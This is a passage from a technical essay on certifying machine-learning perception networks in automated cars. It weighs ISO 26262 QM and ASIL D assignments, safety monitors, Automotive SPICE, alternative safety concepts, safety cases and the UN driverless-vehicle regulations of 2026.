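| Steering into the central barrier | No | A lane check that can override the steering |
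| Braking hard on an open road | No | A limit on braking when the monitor detects nothing ahead |
| Continuing into dense fog | No | A visibility check that slows or stops the car |
| Driving in a lane closed by a red cross | No | A reliable closure signal from traffic control, or evidence that the network recognises the cross |

ISO 21448 also allows developers to restrict the function. If they cannot obtain a reliable closure signal or enough evidence about the network, they can keep the car off motorways with overhead lane signals. This removes the hazard without a better network or monitor, as long as the car can reliably identify those motorways.

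## What the QM assignment saves in certification and what it moves

A QM label exempts the motorway car's developers from most of the work that ISO 26262 prescribes for software. How much this helps them depends on who examines the car. ISO 26262 is voluntary, and conforming to it does not by itself entitle anyone to sell a vehicle.

### Who examines the car

Carmakers write ISO 26262 into their contracts with suppliers, and an assessor judges whether the system achieves functional safety. For a safety goal at ASIL D, the assessor's management, resources and authority to release the product must be independent of the department that did the work. The assessor can still work for the same company, but some manufacturers hire an outside testing company, as NVIDIA did with TÜV SÜD.

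The EU uses type approval, which means an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. The EU's regulation on automated driving systems, published on EUR-Lex, sets performance requirements and tests, and also requires the manufacturer to demonstrate through documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. Under a 2026 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, approval authorities or their technical services (testing organisations that work for them) assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. ISO 26262 documents can serve as evidence, but the network's QM classification doesn't show an assessor what the car does at a red cross.

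In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal official has to accept the QM assignment before the car goes on sale, although some states have rules of their own. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that federal safety standards must be specific and objective, and that no federal regulation for automated driving systems exists yet. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a project examining how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly those with automated driving. NHTSA can still investigate after a car is on sale, as it did with Tesla's false braking.

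### The work at ASIL D and at QM

| Item | Learned component at ASIL D | Learned component at QM |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Safety requirements that developers can trace from the safety goal down to each software unit | An ordinary product specification |
| Design methods | The notations, design principles and coding guidelines in Part 6 | The company's own methods |
| Unit tests | Tests derived from each requirement, fault injection, reviews and static analysis | The company's own tests, such as accuracy on images kept out of training |
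| Code coverage | Branch coverage and MC/DC, both strongly recommended | No target |
| Tool qualification | Classify every tool and qualify those whose errors could go unnoticed | None |
| Independent assessment | An assessor from outside the department examines the component's safety evidence | None for the component alone |
| Change control | Analyse how each change affects safety and repeat the verification it affects | Ordinary version control and release approval |

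Of the 83 software methods that Salay and Czarnecki list, 34 deal with designing, verifying and testing individual units, and eight are coding guidelines. The QM assignment removes the need for all 42 in developing the network. The other 41 concern architecture, integration and the final check against the safety requirements. If the network shares a computer with the monitor, developers still need many of these 41 where the two programs interact.

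Part of the saving on the network's weights is nominal, because many of the verification and testing methods could not have been applied to a perception network without adaptation, whatever the budget. The saving is more real for the conventional code around the network, such as the image-scaling program, the matrix multiplication library and the graphics chip driver. Engineers know how to develop such code to ASIL D, but doing so takes a great deal of time.

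Some of the missing work, such as measuring code coverage, would have been of little use. Branch coverage requires tests that take every branch in the program. MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A network's program consists mostly of multiplications and has few decisions, so developers reach both targets easily and learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises a lorry. Salay and Czarnecki concluded that these metrics do not apply directly, but that similar ones could serve the same purpose. One candidate is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates.

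They also proposed requiring a check of why each test passed or failed, which seems more useful. A network may pass every test with broken-down lorries because it has learned to recognise warning triangles, and then miss a lorry whose driver has not put one out. QM does not require anyone to look for this.

Tool qualification depends on whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and on how likely engineers would be to notice. A training framework can introduce errors, and engineers would be unlikely to notice them because its output is a file of numbers that nobody can read. At ASIL D, the developers would have to validate this large framework, which changes with every release. QM removes this duty for the training tools, but not for a simulator that produces evidence about the monitor. If the simulator makes lorries too easy for the range sensor to detect, the developers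 will overestimate the coverage on which the ASIL D claim depends.

The whole system also still needs an independent assessment, because the strictness of that assessment depends on the ASIL of the safety goal, which decomposition does not lower. The assessor will want to examine the QM assignment, including the evidence that the network cannot disable the monitor.

### What QM still demands

ISO 26262 expects the company to have a quality management system, such as one that follows ISO 9001 and its automotive supplement IATF 16949. Many carmakers also require suppliers to pass assessments under Automotive SPICE, a model for judging how well a company runs its development processes. This requirement comes from contracts, since neither ISO 26262 nor vehicle law prescribes Automotive SPICE.

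Until recently the model had nothing specific to machine learning, so developers had to adapt it. Morikawa and Matsubara adapted version 3.1. For example, where the model requires a software architecture, they require documents that define the number of layers, the type of optimiser and the type of training data. They advise developers to keep evidence for every practice and explain it to an independent authority.

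Version 4.0, which the quality centre of the German car industry association VDA published in 2023, contains five processes of its own for machine learning:

- **Requirements analysis (MLE.1):** derive requirements for the network and its data from the software requirements, such as the distance at which it must detect a stationary lorry and the weather that the images must cover.
- **Architecture (MLE.2):** define the model's structure, its interfaces, its training parameters and the computing resources it may use.
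- **Training (MLE.3):** specify how to train and validate the model, assemble the datasets and optimise the model.
- **Model testing (MLE.4):** test the trained model with data that played no part in training, then test the deployed model.
- **Data management (SUP.11):** collect and process the data and check its quality against defined criteria.

Testing the deployed model separately is important because developers often compress a network to fit the car's chip, and the compressed version may miss lorries that the original detected.

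Assessors rate each process from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the team plans and tracks its work and controls the results, and at level 3 it follows a company-wide standard process. None of these levels sets an error rate, so a supplier with excellent processes can deliver a network that misses one lorry in 100 if the customer specified that rate.

A supplier that works this way already does much of the data and testing work that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. The difference between a QM network and one with an integrity level is therefore smaller than it appears in the table, and lies mainly in the safety argument, the tools and the independent assessment.

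### Where the rest of the work goes

To justify QM for the motorway car's network, the manufacturer has to do work elsewhere that a single network at ASIL D, if anyone could build one, would not need:

- develop the monitor and the switch that gives it control to ASIL D, and the fallback driver to the level of the hazards it can cause;
- add a range sensor, a second speed measurement and a computer with its own power supply;
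- limit unnecessary hard braking, at ASIL B or C;
- analyse dependent failures between the monitor and the network, down to shared maps and weather;
- test the integrated system at ASIL D, since the standard requires developers to integrate decomposed elements at the original level;
- carry out the SOTIF analysis for the monitor as well as for the network.

Moving certification work from the network to the monitor has some advantages. The monitor may have a few thousand lines of code, and engineers can apply familiar methods to it. One monitor can also serve several generations of the network, if its coverage holds for each one.

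The manufacturer has to pay for the monitor's extra sensor and computer in every car. If they cost 200 euros per car, the total for 5,000 robotaxis is 1 million euros, which is little compared with the cost of developing a driving network. For a million private cars the total is 200 million euros, and the manufacturer will look hard for a way to let the monitor share the network's sensors and computer. Each shared part is another possible common cause of failure for the engineers to analyse, and may destroy the independence that the QM assignment depends on.

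### Five safety concepts compared

In 2020 Morikawa and Matsubara compared monitoring with four other approaches to making a learned component acceptable under functional safety standards. They gave each approach four ratings on a scale of 0 (no effort), 1 (little or easy), 2 (conventional) and 3 (considerable or difficult), so a lower total is better. They describe the ratings as rough and do not derive them from project data.

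| Concept | New development | Extra hardware | Difficulty | After retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Three or more redundant networks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Assessed learning process | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Measured dangerous failure rate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Proven in use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Morikawa and Matsubara apply an idea from hardware to the redundant networks. ISO 26262 generally treats a combination of three or more independent faults as so improbable that it counts as safe. They suggest treating simultaneous errors of three networks the same way, if the networks use different inputs, or different models, data and teams. This assumes that networks err independently, which is doubtful when the same lorries are hard for all of them to detect. The concept also doesn't change the ASIL of each network.

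With an assessed learning process, the network would get its integrity level from the quality of its development, as conventional software does. Morikawa and Matsubara examined whether four techniques for explaining a network's behaviour could replace the specification, traceability and code review that a network lacks. Each technique helped partially with at least one of these, but none fully replaced any of them. One technique, CORELS, learns a readable list of rules, which they suggest using as a preliminary specification for deriving tests.

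For the measured failure rate, they adapted IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people from machines. If L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D the number of times per hour that the function has to act, the probability P of a safe output must satisfy

P > 1 − L / D

At SIL 3 the specification requires P to exceed 1 − 2.5 · 10⁻⁸. This fits a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, with about four demands an hour. To demonstrate it with 95% confidence by testing alone, developers would need about 120 million independent trials without a dangerous output. For their example, a network that estimates distances, Morikawa and Matsubara instead assume normally distributed errors. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, a tolerance of 5.6 metres on either side is enough, and a few thousand measurements can establish the standard deviation.

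The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. If a network overlooks a lorry and reports the distance to the bridge 300 metres behind it, its error is 300 metres, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. Perception errors are often of this kind, so the method that received the low score of 5 works for well-behaved measurement errors but may fail for the most dangerous ones.

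The last concept, proven in use, relies on experience with an unchanged product. Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets a target of 1.2 billion hours of operation without a relevant incident for ASIL D. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would reach it in a little over three years. During that time the manufacturer could neither retrain the network nor replace the chip it runs on. Morikawa and Matsubara acknowledge this with a 3 for retraining. Few manufacturers would leave a known weakness in a driving network uncorrected for three years to keep the statistical argument valid.

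Morikawa and Matsubara consider monitoring the most applicable concept in practice, despite its score of 7. That score looks too low. They rate the difficulty of monitoring as 1 and explain that it is the same as for conventional systems, but conventional work scores 2 on their scale.

The rating for retraining is a more serious problem. Monitoring receives only 1 point, the lowest of the five, because the paper assumes that developers will only have to repeat the integration test with the new network. Elsewhere it says that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining, since nobody can trace the effects of the new weights in detail. An integration test shows that the monitor still receives its signals and can still apply the brakes, but not that it catches the same share of the new network's errors. In the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, that share fell by 14 to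 19 percentage points between two versions of a network.

Measuring the coverage again after the network is retrained takes a lot of effort. In the earlier example, the network creates a dangerous situation every 10,000 hours and the monitor may miss one in 500. To confirm that miss rate with 95% confidence, the developers need about 1,500 of these situations without a miss. The retrained network would take 15 million hours to produce them, as long as testing the whole car directly. Staged situations are much quicker to collect, but they reflect what the testers imagined rather than the new network's weaknesses. In a good simulator, the network itself can create the situations, so the effort depends mostly on how far the developers can trust the simulator.

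If monitoring scored 2 for difficulty and 2 or 3 for retraining, its total would be 9 or 10, and only redundant networks would be worse. The exact total means little, because adding the scores treats a point of hardware cost as equal to a point of difficulty. But the correction does show that the case for monitoring depends on how often the manufacturer retrains, except when the monitor's coverage follows from a proof, as with the lidar monitor by Jackson and colleagues.

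### An integrity level for the network itself

If monitoring leaves so much work to do, the manufacturer could do some of that work on the network instead and claim an integrity level for it. If the monitor's coverage stays the same, halving the number of dangerous situations the network creates halves the risk. For a hazard such as the red cross, which the monitor does not cover, improving the network may be the only option besides restricting where the car drives. A required ASIL would also give suppliers a commercial reason to search for rare errors, which they have little reason to spend money on under a contract for a QM component.

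If a network could reach ASIL B and meet the requirement by itself, the rules would allow a split into B(D) and B(D), and the monitor would need only ASIL B.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how an AI system can achieve an ASIL, as CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) points out. Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, propose filling this gap by adding three phases to the development cycle: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. Developers define properties for the result of each phase, such as robustness, interpretability and the handling of uncertainty, and test them with methods designed for machine learning. The more effective the methods are at achieving these properties, the higher the ASIL. Gracić and Pawelke took this grading from IEC 61508, which assigns a degree of rigour to test methods.

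Development teams at Volkswagen already use the concept. One developer there said it helped the team find and document "white spots" in the data for its model. That is useful, and would be at QM too. CARIAD does not say which ASIL, if any, a network has reached this way, or how many dangerous errors the methods found.

It is hard to know whether these methods are effective. Engineers have decades of experience with reviews and branch tests of conventional software, and they still rely on judgement to relate these methods to failure rates. Nobody has comparable experience with tests of robustness or interpretability. Two networks could pass the same tests and miss very different numbers of lorries. An ASIL based on methods alone might therefore give the manufacturer more confidence in the network than it deserves, which is a worse mistake than labelling it QM and distrusting it. A credible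 ASIL would need a measured rate of dangerous errors as well as the process evidence.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* instead builds the redundancy into the network. If the camera fails, the encoder for another sensor continues to supply the shared representation. The paper compares the step that fuses the signals to a hardware voter, but engineers trust a voter because it is simple enough to verify completely, and the fusion step is itself learned.

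### A safety argument for the whole vehicle

Some safety engineers would rather start from the vehicle than from the integrity levels of its parts. UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument in which evidence supports detailed claims, which in turn support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address but prescribes no particular technology or test result. It requires both an independent assessment and checks by the company. Manufacturers can use their work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as evidence.

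In a safety case for the motorway car, the QM label would prove nothing by itself. Each of the five premises would become a claim with its own evidence, such as sensor measurements for the second and stopping tests for the third. The safety case would also have to cover the red cross, where the claim that the monitor averts the hazard is plainly false. This is a considerable advantage over a table of ASILs, which can omit a hazard without any sign that it is missing.

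Other organisations have moved in the same direction. According to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), the group's 2019 guidelines covered only the safety case that ISO 26262 requires. The 2024 document widens the scope to the prevention of harm and covers the vehicle from development and manufacturing through operation to decommissioning. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems, including after deployment. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems that were in operation or under development before its publication.

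The people who write a safety case want to release the car, so they may collect evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. An integrity level at least obliges them to do certain work even if they think it unnecessary. It therefore makes sense to keep ASIL D for the monitor within the safety case, and to add evidence on what the ASIL does not measure, especially the monitor's coverage and the network's error rate.

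### The UN rules of 2026

International vehicle regulation now takes the same approach. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's approvals under a 1958 agreement. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for the parties to a 1998 agreement, which include the United States.

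Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The treaty's parties have six months to object from 30 July 2026, the date of the official notice (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

The rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system throughout the driving system's life and submit it to audits (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) also lists a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment among the draft's requirements. The general performance standard is that of "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving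 systems*.

Sidley found that the draft sets no quantitative performance limits and mandates no particular technology. A co-chair of the group that wrote the draft told the World Forum that the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). A manufacturer can therefore build a QM network with a monitor around it, but has to justify the design by its results.

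Some of the qualitative requirements are directly relevant to monitors. The driving system must detect and respond to objects and events that matter for driving, including a red cross, however the network labels it. If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. Uber's design before the Tempe crash withheld hard braking when braking could reduce the impact but not prevent it, which would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

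Monitoring in service could also supply some of the evidence that testing cannot. If the manufacturer records every intervention of the monitor, it can estimate how often each version of the network creates dangerous situations that the monitor detects. The record omits situations that the monitor misses, so the manufacturer needs an additional indicator. The European Commission tested two candidates, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on recorded drives with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. Distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

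Authorities have not yet settled how they will examine all this. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. A few days later the United Kingdom and its approval authority considered whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately from the vehicle. Separate approval would avoid repeated assessments, but they warned that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Both problems would affect a manufacturer that buys a QM network from one company and has to show that another company's monitor covers its errors.

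Japan has asked for a discussion of end-to-end systems. It is concerned that investigators could not reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of an accident, and it has raised the possibility of special requirements. If regulators adopted such requirements, the requirements would apply directly to the learned component, and a monitor might no longer be enough to keep that component out of the assessment.

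The United States can decide how much of the global regulation to adopt, and Sidley thinks it will almost certainly not write the text into national law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, to which it may add chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, and is collecting comments until 31 July 2027.

Type approval limits the benefit of a QM label most clearly when a network is retrained. In 2022 the UN working party on automated vehicles took the view that a new version of AI software needs approval if the software is relevant to type approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The World Forum's recommendations of June 2024, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), state that updates must not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. A network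 that drives the car is relevant to type approval whether its developers label it QM or ASIL D.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit a manufacturer's management system for AI, including its data, testing and change control, so that they would not have to repeat the approval for each new model. This would make frequent retraining practical. It would also leave the manufacturer responsible for finding out when a better network had made the monitor less effective, so the audit would have to check that the manufacturer tests the network and monitor together after every change.
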